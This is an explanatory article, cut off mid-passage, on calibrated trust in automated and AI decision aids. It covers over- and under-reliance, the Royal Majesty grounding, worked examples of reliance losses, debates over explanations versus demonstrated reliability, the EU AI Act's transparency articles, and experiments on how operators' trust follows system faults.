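# Calibrated trust in AI decisions: what explanation and user involvement do to reliance

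## What calibrated trust means

Calibrated trust is trust in a machine that matches what the machine can do. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, where researchers wanted to know why pilots, ships' officers and plant operators sometimes followed automatic systems that had failed and at other times refused systems that worked. AI researchers have since applied it to people who get advice from a model on a diagnosis, an investment or a legal question. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that both groups still cite for their definitions, begins with examples of people trusting automation too much and too little.

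The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground in June 1995 on its way from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explained the failure in a letter to the cruise line, *Safety Recommendation* (1997). About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the GPS receiver's antenna cable came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, a mode that estimates position from speed and heading. The autopilot had no means of detecting the change and stopped correcting for wind and current, so the ship drifted off course for the rest of the trip. According to the full accident report, the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the officers plotted their position every hour from the GPS and kept a second radio-navigation receiver as a backup. The second officer told the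 master that he had seen an expected buoy when he had not. When lookouts reported a yellow light, then red lights, then blue and white water ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

At about 22:25 on 10 June the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket, 17 miles from where its officers believed it to be. (Lee and See say it drifted for 24 hours, but by the NTSB's times it was more than 33.) Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first among the probable causes, which also included poor training and flaws in the system's design.

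Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and trusted automation too little. Shoshana Zuboff studied three mills for a 1988 book, as operators moved from checking pulp by hand to watching computer screens. Lee and See report that some of them rejected the new automatic controllers, which reduced the gains the controllers could have brought. One operator told Zuboff that he used to know how the boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire, and that he felt uncomfortable without those signs. *I wouldn’t bank on IT*, a review of the book, describes a "crisis of trust" in which workers wondered what the symbols on their screens really meant and made do with closed-circuit television of the floors they used to walk. Encouraging more trust in machines might have helped the mills, but it would not have helped the Royal Majesty.

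### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Trustworthiness is what the system can actually do in the conditions in which people use it. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver was accurate to within 100 metres while it had satellite signals, but it was much less trustworthy once its antenna cable came loose. Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's advice or leaving a task to it.

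Lee and See define trust as an attitude. Other writers define it as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to someone else, and some define it as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See draw on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, for whom beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and other factors also affect intentions and behaviour, so defining trust as either one mixes it up with those factors. The distinction is easy to lose. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) cites Lee and See as its source for trust as a user's "willingness to be vulnerable", which is the sort of definition they decided against.

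People sometimes leave a system unused even though they trust it. An operator may have no time to switch the automation on, or setting it up may take more effort than it saves. She may also trust the system but trust herself more, sometimes without good reason. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, the experimenters based an automatic aid on the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, yet the participants had more confidence in their own ability.

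People can also use a system without trusting it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, a 1988 review of Zuboff's book, mentions mill workers who now had a screen in front of them instead of the pulp and depended on a machine they did not trust. People also rely on a system they doubt when they doubt themselves more, and they sometimes give it a task just to see how it behaves.

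In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) point out that researchers distinguish calibrated trust from appropriate reliance in theory but measure them in largely the same way, for instance by how often users follow a model's predictions. That count measures reliance but doesn't show whether trust produced it, which researchers often don't ask.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

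Lee and See graph a person's trust on the vertical axis against the system's capability on the horizontal axis. Trust is calibrated on the diagonal, where it equals capability. Overtrust lies above the diagonal and distrust lies below it.

A person can trust a system the right amount on average and still be a poor judge of it. Suppose a system is right in 50% to 95% of cases, depending on the kind of case, and a user's trust in it stays between 70% and 75% throughout. Lee and See call this poor resolution. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates the cases or conditions in which the system does well from those in which it does badly. When resolution is good, trust varies over as wide a range as capability does.

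They add two kinds of specificity. Functional specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to particular functions and modes of a system. A driver who trusts a car to hold its lane but not to brake for a pedestrian has more of it than a driver who trusts "the car". Temporal specificity is how closely trust keeps up as capability changes from one moment to the next, whether through weather, bad maintenance or a fault. The Royal Majesty's officers lacked the temporal kind. Their trust was about right for a GPS receiver in working order, and it stayed where it was when the receiver changed mode. (Trust does move with a system's successes and failures, though usually with a lag.)

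In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley use "misuse" for over-reliance on automation and "disuse" for the opposite failure, in which people reject what the automation can do. Research on AI advice more often uses the terms "over-reliance" and "under-reliance", and *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), on explainable AI, treats the two pairs as equivalent. When the system gives an answer in each case, the terms can be defined more precisely. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right, and appropriate reliance is following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

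Automation bias is a person's tendency to favour automated advice and neglect contrary information. The second officer is close to a textbook case, since his lookouts were calling out lights that should not have been there. But a person can over-rely without any bias. If a system's wrong answer fits everything the user could have known, following it was reasonable, but a count of errors will still include it as over-reliance.

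### What trust can rest on

Lee and See group the reasons for trusting a system into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, especially how reliably it has done the task. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that.

Lee and See's scheme parallels an older one for trust between people, which is based on ability, integrity and benevolence. Benevolence is hard to apply to machines because they have no goodwill. Lee and See respond that automation embodies its designers' intentions. In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) object more strongly that, properly speaking, people rely on objects rather than trust them. They argue that trust requires attributing intentions to the other party,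 so that a failure feels like a betrayal. They still use the word "trust" because users so often treat automated systems as if they were people.

The officers of the Royal Majesty had plenty of evidence about their navigation equipment's performance but very little about its process. The NTSB found that none of them, except possibly the navigator, seemed fully proficient with the equipment, and cited their ignorance of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode. The second officer had learned the system by reading manuals, watching colleagues and using it under supervision, nearly always in routine conditions. A performance record covers only the conditions that produced it. Users who understand a system's process can recognize when those conditions have ended, which is one reason to think that explaining a system to its users might help. Purpose matters most at the start, before there is any record.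 In an experiment by Muir and Moray that Lee and See discuss, operators who had a written description of what the automation was for began with high trust for that reason.

### A hundred cases

Suppose a user and a system each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both are right on 60, only the system on 20, only the user on 10, and neither on 10. The user alone scores 70 and the system alone 80. Because each question has two answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong, which happens on 30 questions. How the user handles the system's advice matters only on those 30.

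| How the user treats disagreements | Right where only the system is right (of 20) | Right where only the user is right (of 10) | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows the system | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Always follows it | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Follows it in 80%, at random | 16 | 2 | 78 |
| Follows it in 80%, choosing as well as possible | 20 | 6 | 86 |
| Follows it only when it is right | 20 | 10 | 90 |

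The user in the third row knows that the system is right 80% of the time and follows it 80% of the time. This user does worse than one who trusts the system blindly, even though matching reliance to accuracy sounds like calibration. If the user follows the system at random in a share *p* of the disagreements, the expected score is 60 + 20*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 70 + 10*p*, which is highest when *p* = 1. Using the system's accuracy in disagreements, where it is right only two times in three, does not help either. A user who follows it at random in two thirds of disagreements scores just under 77.

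Resolution improves the score. Let *h* be the share of the 20 cases where only the system is right in which the user follows it, and *f* the share of the 10 cases where the system is wrong in which the user follows it. The score is 70 + 20*h* − 10*f*, which beats blind trust whenever 2*h* − *f* is greater than 1. Someone who follows the system in 90% of the first group and 50% of the second scores 83. The user has to tell the two groups apart to some degree, but can be far from perfect.

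*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns this kind of accounting into a general method. It defines the reliance level as the probability that a person chooses the system's answer when the two disagree. The baseline is the better of the human alone and the system alone, here 80. The benchmark is the score of a perfectly rational person who sees the same information, here taken as 90. The method also calculates how well a rational person could do at the user's own reliance level, which for the random user is 86 (the fourth row). She falls 12 points short of the benchmark, 4 from relying on the system too much (reliance loss) and 8 from relying on it in the wrong cases (discrimination loss).

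By the ordinary count of errors, she follows the system 8 times when it is wrong and rejects it 4 times when it is right. Although this looks like over-reliance, making her more sceptical would lower her score unless she also got better at telling when the system is wrong. Guo and colleagues see the same contradiction in published experiments, where teams score below the AI alone, which suggests that people trust it too little, yet most of their losses come from accepting its wrong answers. They re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which participants answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI of comparable accuracy. They found that participants lost little by following the AI too often and much more by following it on the wrong questions.

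The 90 is a ceiling because it assumes that something in each case shows who is right. If nothing does, the best policy is to follow the system every time, even when it is wrong, and the rational score is 80.

### What the evidence can reach

Calibration can be judged only when there is a correct answer to compare against, and Benk and Sokol think the field has applied the idea well beyond problems that have one. In their example, a hiker in fog asks a decision aid which of two paths to take. It recommends the shorter one, and it is right about the distance. She follows it, finds no trees to shelter her from a thunderstorm, slips and injures her head. Her trust in the aid's answer was well placed, but distance was the wrong thing to ask about. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration suits problems whose options and goals are already settled, not that trust is irrelevant. That seems right, and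 such problems are much more common in experiments than in the decisions people make at work.

Experiments supply most of the evidence on how to improve calibration. Wischnewski and colleagues searched more than 1,000 papers for studies that compared people's trust with a system's known capability, and found 96. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can tell whether trust should have risen without knowing how good the system was. The 96 papers contain 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies. The laboratory studies that reported whom they recruited used mostly students. Such experiments can show what caused a change in reliance, but only over a short task with little at stake. Questionnaires, and meta-analyses that pool many studies, cover more people and more systems, but a questionnaire mostly records how people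 rate their trust overall. For people who depend on a system for years and may die if it fails, the evidence is a long case study of fighter pilots and an automatic system that keeps their aircraft from hitting the ground. Records of systems in daily use come closest to ordinary working life, but nobody holds other conditions constant there.

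## The arguments for explaining decisions to users

An explanation is information about why or how a system reached an output, such as highlighted inputs, similar past cases or a written rationale. As early as 1983, the computer scientist William Swartout, who built a system for creating consulting programs that could explain themselves, pointed out that a doctor who consults an expert can ask whether the expert considered some factor, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. He wanted the same from a computer consultant. People have since argued that explanations might let users catch a system's errors, predict what it will do in untested conditions, and answer for a decision or contest it.

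### Catching errors

Even a good system makes errors, and some of them come from bad reasons. If an explanation shows those reasons to a user who knows the subject well enough to recognize them as bad, she can override the system in those cases and follow it in the rest. That would improve the resolution of her trust, which an overall accuracy figure cannot do.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives an example of an explanation helping a user spot a possible error. If a model diagnoses lung cancer from a CT scan but highlights a region outside the lung, the radiologist has good reason to doubt the diagnosis. Fok and Weld think such clear signs of error are rare. A system can be wrong for a believable reason. For example, a model might call a film review positive because the review opens with praise for the special effects, although it ends by calling the film terrible. A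 system can also be right for a bad reason, in which case the user may reject a correct answer, and even if she doesn't, she has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok concludes that an explanation helps with a decision only as far as it lets the user verify the answer. If a model says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace, the user can verify the answer by reading that sentence. Highlighting doesn't help with the film review, so the task matters more than the technique. Mazes also suit explanations, because finding a way out takes far longer than following a path that someone has drawn. The user can confirm a correct path this way, but a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit. Verification can also be partial, and Fok expects that a path covering 90% of the route would still help. But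 nobody can verify today whether a defendant will commit another crime, whatever the model highlights.

Fok supports this with a table of 29 results from published experiments. In all five where he judged that the explanation allowed verification, people with the system did better than either alone. In three of the other 24, the team also did better than either alone, but it did so even when people saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. The split is very neat, and it depends on Fok's own judgement of which explanations allowed verification.

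### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

A user who understands how a system works can foresee some of the failures that its record leaves out. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver had a good record, but that record did not cover a loose antenna cable. In Fok's example, an experienced photographer can override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because she knows that the camera sets its exposure for scenes of average brightness.

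Rich Caruana and colleagues found that their most accurate model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, a neural network, ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to admit could have denied them that treatment. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see and change how much weight asthma carried.

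For this purpose the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model does. Fok points out that an explanation need not be faithful to help a user check a single answer. A path through a maze, for example, is just as useful if the system found it some other way. Many explanations are post-hoc, produced by a separate method for a finished model too complex for anyone to follow. In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) collect evidence that such explanations are often unfaithful. For instance, some methods that highlight parts of an image produced much the same highlights after researchers had randomized the model's parameters. A user could not learn from those highlights how the model would behave elsewhere.

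### Answering for a decision and contesting it

People who make decisions about others owe them reasons. A loan officer who refuses an applicant because of a score, but cannot say what the score reflects, has no reason to give her, so she has nothing to dispute. If she learns that the model counted a debt she has already repaid, she can show proof of repayment.

This argument also depends on explanations being faithful, because an unfaithful one can lead people to contest the wrong thing. Afroogh and colleagues mention an explanation that made a criminal-justice model appear to rely on defendants' race when it probably relied on their age, which was correlated with race in the data.

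Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that people can be responsible for outputs they cannot explain. Doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them, and patients still hold them responsible for how they use the scans. To choose a treatment, a patient needs to know the options, their risks and how they fit her values, and a doctor can discuss these without knowing how a model ranked the options. If a system offers only one treatment, the patient loses her choice whether or not anyone understands the algorithm. The argument is convincing for a consultation, where the doctor has other evidence and the patient makes the choice, but less so for the loan, where the score may be the only evidence.

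### The case for relying on a good record

Some philosophers, writing mostly about medicine, argue that a system's demonstrated reliability is reason enough to trust it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilizes mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that this was false. Experienced doctors also often can't say how they reached a judgement. If we accept all this in medicine, it seems odd to require explanations from a model that has passed its trials. Choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it means missing diagnoses that the more accurate one would have caught.

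On this view, the pneumonia network correctly predicted deaths among patients who get normal care. The danger was in using it to decide who needs that care, which nobody had tested it for. The remedy is to approve a model for particular tasks, as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions.

Durán and Jongsma support this position with a theory they call computational reliabilism. According to this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a model's result if the process that produced it usually gives trustworthy results. Four kinds of evidence can show that it does: tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results don't depend on a quirk of the model, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. They also object to explanation itself. If a second algorithm draws a heatmap to show how a skin-cancer model reached its diagnosis, the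 doctor understands that algorithm no better than the model, so she has no grounds for thinking that the heatmap is right.

Durán and Jongsma hold that reliability justifies a doctor in believing an algorithm's result but not yet in acting on it. They describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of infection in premature babies. To be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics at once, and another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. The algorithm's accuracy doesn't settle which of them is right. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of this compelling but still saw reasons for fear, starting with the gap between justified belief and justified action. Durán and Jongsma's *Response to our reviewers* lists two worries that several critics shared: whether reliabilism can replace transparency, and whether reliability is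 enough to produce trust.

Another reply is that even if the accuracy figures are right, the more accurate model may not be better for patients. A diagnosis helps a patient only through what she and her doctor do with it. A less accurate model that doctors interpret correctly could therefore leave patients better off than a more accurate one that they misread.

The biggest difficulty with relying on a system's record, though, is that a good record may not carry over to a new place. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's adviser on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Doctors in Copenhagen could not have learned from the New York record whether it applied to them. A record also gives users only one overall figure, which doesn't help them tell which answers to doubt. In the example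 of the hundred questions, a user with nothing else to go on could not score more than 80. Durán and Jongsma also count transparency as a sign of reliability, so the two sides are closer than their papers' titles suggest.

### Models that need no separate explanation

One response to unreliable explanations of black boxes is to stop using black boxes. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people who make high-stakes decisions should use models that are interpretable from the start, and gives examples from criminal justice, healthcare and computer vision. An interpretable model, such as a short list of rules or a sum of a few weighted factors, is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the model. She warns that explaining black boxes instead is likely to perpetuate bad practice. In one of her illustrations,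 retold by Afroogh and colleagues, an algorithm produced a highlighted image to explain why a picture of a dog might be labelled "husky", and almost the same image to explain the label "flute".

Durán and Jongsma answer that building only interpretable models may defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to find patterns too complex for people. The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model should be measured for each task. Caruana's team accepted some loss and thought it worthwhile.

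Interpretable models fit some of the arguments for explanation better than others. An applicant who reads the true weights behind her score can contest them, and a developer can spot a strange weight on asthma before any patient is at risk. The argument that explanations help people catch errors in single cases fits less well, because even the true weights don't reveal whether a particular defendant will reoffend. Fok reports no significant difference in how well people decide with interpretable models and with post-hoc explanations.

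### What checking costs

All of this assumes that users will look at the explanation and think about it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) treat that as a choice in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Users can do the task themselves, check the system's answer, or rely on the system. They weigh the time and effort of doing or checking the task against what they gain from a right answer. For example, people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss, because a mistake would be embarrassing.

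An explanation changes whether people check an AI's answer only if it makes checking easier. In some earlier experiments it did not, because reading the explanation of an answer to a comprehension question took about as much effort as reading the passage. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that explanations would reduce over-reliance more when the task is hard, the explanation is easy to follow and the reward is high, and their maze experiments supported this.

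A simple formula captures much of their verbal account. The user checks when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is her estimate of the chance that the system is wrong, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of checking.

| | Estimated chance of error | Expected loss if she doesn't check | Cost of checking | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 5% | 5 | 8 | No |
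| Explanation makes checking easier | 5% | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| Explanation only makes the system seem more reliable | 2% | 2 | 3 | No |

The loss is 100 throughout. The numbers are illustrative and assume that a check always finds the error. If it found only half the errors, checking would save only 2.5 on average, so it wouldn't be worth doing even at a cost of 3.

In the first row she is right not to check, although counting errors will show over-reliance in 5% of her decisions. In the last row, not checking is a mistake only if her estimate is wrong. She saves effort if the system really errs 2% of the time, but if it still errs 5% of the time, the explanation has led her to skip a check worth making.

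She would also benefit from knowing which cases the system is more likely to get wrong. Suppose it is wrong 1% of the time in 90% of cases and 41% of the time in the other 10%, which still averages 5%. If something on the screen lets her tell these cases apart, she checks only the risky 10%, even at the original cost of 8. Her average loss per case, including the cost of checking, falls from 5 to 1.7, compared with 3 if she checked everything at the reduced cost.

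The third row is close to what Afroogh and colleagues say usually happens. They list five assumptions of explainable AI that they consider false, the last being that explanations can calibrate users' trust. They argue that people tend to treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content, and that a language model's written rationale can misstate how it reached its answer. They criticize only post-hoc explanations, not interpretable models. They want qualified experts to test and certify systems instead of relying on explanations. They cite acetaminophen as a precedent, since patients took it safely for decades while its mechanism remained partly unknown.

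Some critics of explanations cite evidence that explanations often fail to calibrate trust and sometimes make it worse. But some explanations can calibrate trust, such as a path through a maze, which a user can check. The critics also argue that if a second model built to explain a black box matches it completely, the black box was never needed, and if it doesn't, a third model must explain how the two relate, and then a fourth. But people often use incomplete descriptions, such as road maps, without a description of what was left out. The critics propose certification instead. Like any record of reliability, it helps a user decide how far to trust a system overall, but not whether to trust a particular recommendation. For individual recommendations, they suggest prompts that make users ask why the recommendation might be wrong.

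### How much an explanation could add

Guo and colleagues' method measures how much an explanation could help. The most that combining human and system can gain is the gap between the method's baseline and its rational benchmark, which is 10 points in the example of the hundred questions. Dividing each loss by that gap makes different experiments comparable. The user who followed the system at random in 80% of disagreements had a reliance loss of 0.4 and a discrimination loss of 0.8. These add up to more than the whole possible gain, so she did worse than the system alone.

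The two losses have different remedies. A user who misjudges how often the system is right may only need its accuracy figure, but one who knows the figure and still follows the system in the wrong cases needs help recognizing those cases. Guo and colleagues suggest showing this second user how the system's recommendations relate to the truth, whereas most explanations describe the rule the system uses to decide.

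A perfectly rational user would gain nothing from most explanations, because she already has the facts of the case and the system's answer, and an explanation computed from those two adds no information. It can still save real people some of the work of using what they have. Fok's encyclopedia sentence does add information if the user didn't have the encyclopedia.

Some experiments leave explanations almost no room to help. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They found that the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational benchmark barely exceeded the AI alone, so no explanation could have made the team much better than the AI.

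Fok would redefine appropriate reliance as following the system in cases where the user should expect it to do better than she would. Users would then not be blamed for errors nobody could have foreseen, such as failing to predict which of two loan applicants who were identical on paper would default. Guo and colleagues also judge a user against what she could have known, but they have to estimate that from data. When every case is unique, the simplest estimate treats each outcome as if it had been knowable, which makes the benchmark too high, so they repeated their analysis with similar cases grouped together. Their conclusions held.

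### What EU law asks

The EU's AI Act makes parts of these arguments legal duties for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough that the organizations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could create risks. Much of this information describes the system's performance and limits, which is the kind of evidence that defenders of opaque models ask for.

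Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. On the cost-of-checking account, awareness alone may not change much. If a wrong answer costs 100 and a check costs 8, the user has a reason to check only if she puts the chance of error above 8%, and a warning may not raise her estimate that far.

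Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of some decisions that affect them. The right applies when an organization bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act, other than a system for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention the model's inner workings, so an organization could arguably comply without explaining them, much as Durán and Jongsma recommend for doctors.

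The high-risk duties, which include Articles 13 and 14, do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had entered into force and postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in the areas the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

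## Experiments on how trust follows a system's successes and errors

Many people get no explanation of the automation they work with and learn what it can do by using it. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this learning in simulated plants, cockpits and cars. They make the automation fail on purpose and ask people after each run how much they trust it.

### A simulated milk plant

Much of the early work used a computer simulation of a plant that pasteurizes milk. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, had operators run it with a pump they could control by hand or leave to an automatic controller. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, rebuilt the simulation from their description. Raw milk flows from a vat through a heater. Milk that comes out between 70 and 85°C counts as pasteurized. Cooler milk goes back to the vat,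 and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator sets the heater by hand and tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible without letting the vat run empty.

The experimenters built faults into the pump, so that it might deliver 10% more milk than requested or an amount that varied at random around the request. The display of the pump's rate might be wrong in the same two ways. Including the faultless versions, there were nine combinations of pump and display. Jieun Lee's participants ran each combination four times and rated their trust after every run.

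Muir and Moray found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that had no effect on the plant's output. This can be reasonable, since a harmless flaw can be a symptom of others. Operators who distrusted one function of a component came to distrust its other functions too, but not a separate component of the same plant, so their trust had some of what Lee and See call functional specificity. They used the automation they trusted, took over by hand from the automation they distrusted, and kept a closer watch on automation they trusted less.

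Lee and Moray (1992) tracked trust from run to run in the same kind of plant. According to Jieun Lee, trust was lowest when a fault first appeared, then partly recovered even while the fault continued. John Lee, who later wrote the review with See, reports in his 1992 dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, that the effects of a fault spread over several runs, whether the fault was brief or lasting.

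A lag like this makes trust too high at some times and too low at others. As an invented example, suppose trust is scored out of 100, and its level after each run is 70% of its previous level plus 30% of the level the latest run justifies.

| | Before the fault | Run with the fault | One run later | Two runs later | Three runs later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault lasts one run: trust the plant deserves | 80 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
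| Fault lasts one run: operator's trust | 80 | 68 | 72 | 74 | 76 |
| Fault continues: trust the plant deserves | 80 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fault continues: operator's trust | 80 | 68 | 60 | 54 | 50 |

The same operator trusts the plant too little after a brief fault and too much during a lasting one. She can't avoid both errors by adjusting her trust faster or slower, because when a fault first appears she doesn't know which kind it is. This simple rule doesn't reproduce the partial recovery that Lee and Moray saw during a continuing fault. Operators may have learned to work around the fault, as they could with a pump that always delivers 10% too much.

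FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists Jieun Lee's replication of the 1996 study as failed. Lee tested 12 male students but analysed only nine, because three let the plant crash. A display with random errors lowered the nine students' trust from 83 to 75 on a 100-point scale. Faults in the pump itself had no clear effect on their overall trust.

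The replication failure mainly concerns a theory about how trust grows. Muir and Moray found that operators' trust at first depended mostly on faith, the expectation that the machine would cope with situations they had not yet seen. Later it depended on whether they could count on the machine, and finally on whether they could predict it from moment to moment. In the replication, whether people could count on the machine was the best predictor of trust at every stage. With so few participants and such similar questions, neither result is very secure.

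Jieun Lee's participants used the automatic pump more in runs where they reported more trust, with a correlation of 0.31. But three of the nine controlled the pump only by hand and three used only the automatic mode, whatever the fault. These six participants did not change what they did as their trust rose and fell, so the correlation must partly reflect differences between people.

### Trust minus confidence in one's own skill

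Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators chose automatic control according to the difference between their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual skill. In outline, their model is

*A* = *r* × *A*(previous run) + *w* × (*T* − *S*) + *b*

where *A* is the share of time in automatic mode, *T* is trust, *S* is self-confidence, *r* and *w* are weights, and *b* is a personal leaning towards automatic or manual control. In John Lee's dissertation, a model of this type accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in how much operators used the plant's three automatic controllers. The personal leanings matched operators' general attitudes to automation. Some of that fit comes from habit, since a person who always works by hand is easy to predict without asking about trust.

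Under the model, someone can start using a system more without trusting it more. Suppose an operator has no bias toward manual or automatic control and rates her trust at 6 out of 10 and her own skill at 7, so she works by hand. If she then has a bad day at the manual controls and her self-confidence falls to 4, she will switch to automatic, though the controller has not improved. Training that makes people more confident can have the opposite effect, and whether the result is better depends on whether the confidence is justified.

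Self-confidence may also explain the biggest difference between the two pasteurizer studies. Muir and Moray's operators spent about 12% of their time in automatic mode, and Jieun Lee's spent about 64%. Jieun Lee proposes that people have become used to automation since the 1980s. But participants also said in interviews that they found the task hard and expected the automatic pump to score better, which suggests low self-confidence.

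An operator can sensibly use trust minus self-confidence to decide whether she or the system should do a whole job, but the result can't be better than what the better of the two would achieve alone. To beat both, as in the example of the hundred questions, she has to know in which cases her own judgement is better. A single rating of the pump after each run doesn't show whether she could tell good moments from bad ones during the run.

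### Seeing an algorithm err

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which a statistical model made forecasts, such as how well business-school students would do. Participants saw the forecasts and results of the model, a human, both or neither, then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's forecasts or the human's. The model was the better forecaster, but people who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

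In Lee and Moray's terms, an error by the algorithm lowered trust in it more than an equal or larger error by a person lowered confidence in that person. The participants had enough information to choose correctly, so their choices are clearer evidence of under-reliance than a drop in a trust rating would be. People who had not seen the algorithm perform were more willing to use it, so the result doesn't show a general dislike of algorithms.

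People in these studies also made only one choice and did not keep working with the model, so its later successes could not win back their trust. The same happens in ordinary work when people stop using a system and stop paying attention to it. They may never find out that it was good, whereas people who trust a system too much will eventually run into its errors. Dietvorst and colleagues later tested whether letting people adjust the model's forecasts would keep them using it.

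Users are often told how accurate a system is before they see it make any errors. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) gave people recruited online a model that predicted the outcomes of speed dates. They varied both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. They measured trust through ratings and how often people changed their own answer to match the model's. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on the accuracy participants observed.

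The more observations a user has, the more weight she should give them. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer out of 20 questions right, so a user who sees it score 16 has little reason to doubt a 90% figure that comes from thousands of similar cases. She has much more reason if her cases differ from the ones its developers tested, as the patients in Copenhagen may have differed from those in New York. People who let a few visible errors outweigh the stated figure are making a mistake if their cases are similar to the tested ones, but perhaps not if they differ.

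Commentators now worry more about people who follow chatbots too readily. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Straits Times column on human oversight, mentions two Wharton academics who coined the term "cognitive surrender" for a user who adopts an AI's judgement as her own. This extreme over-reliance is compatible with algorithm aversion. The people in Dietvorst's studies saw the right answers afterwards and so knew when the model had erred, whereas someone who asks a chatbot a question often never learns whether the answer was wrong.

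### Watching a system that seldom fails

People who supervise automation have to notice its failures, which is harder after it has worked well for a long time. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this in two experiments with 40 people using a desktop flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), which all three also worked on, describes in detail what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

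Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks by hand while an automatic routine monitored four meters for faults and corrected them. The researchers told participants that the routine was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. The routine caught 14 in every block for some participants and 9 in every block for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

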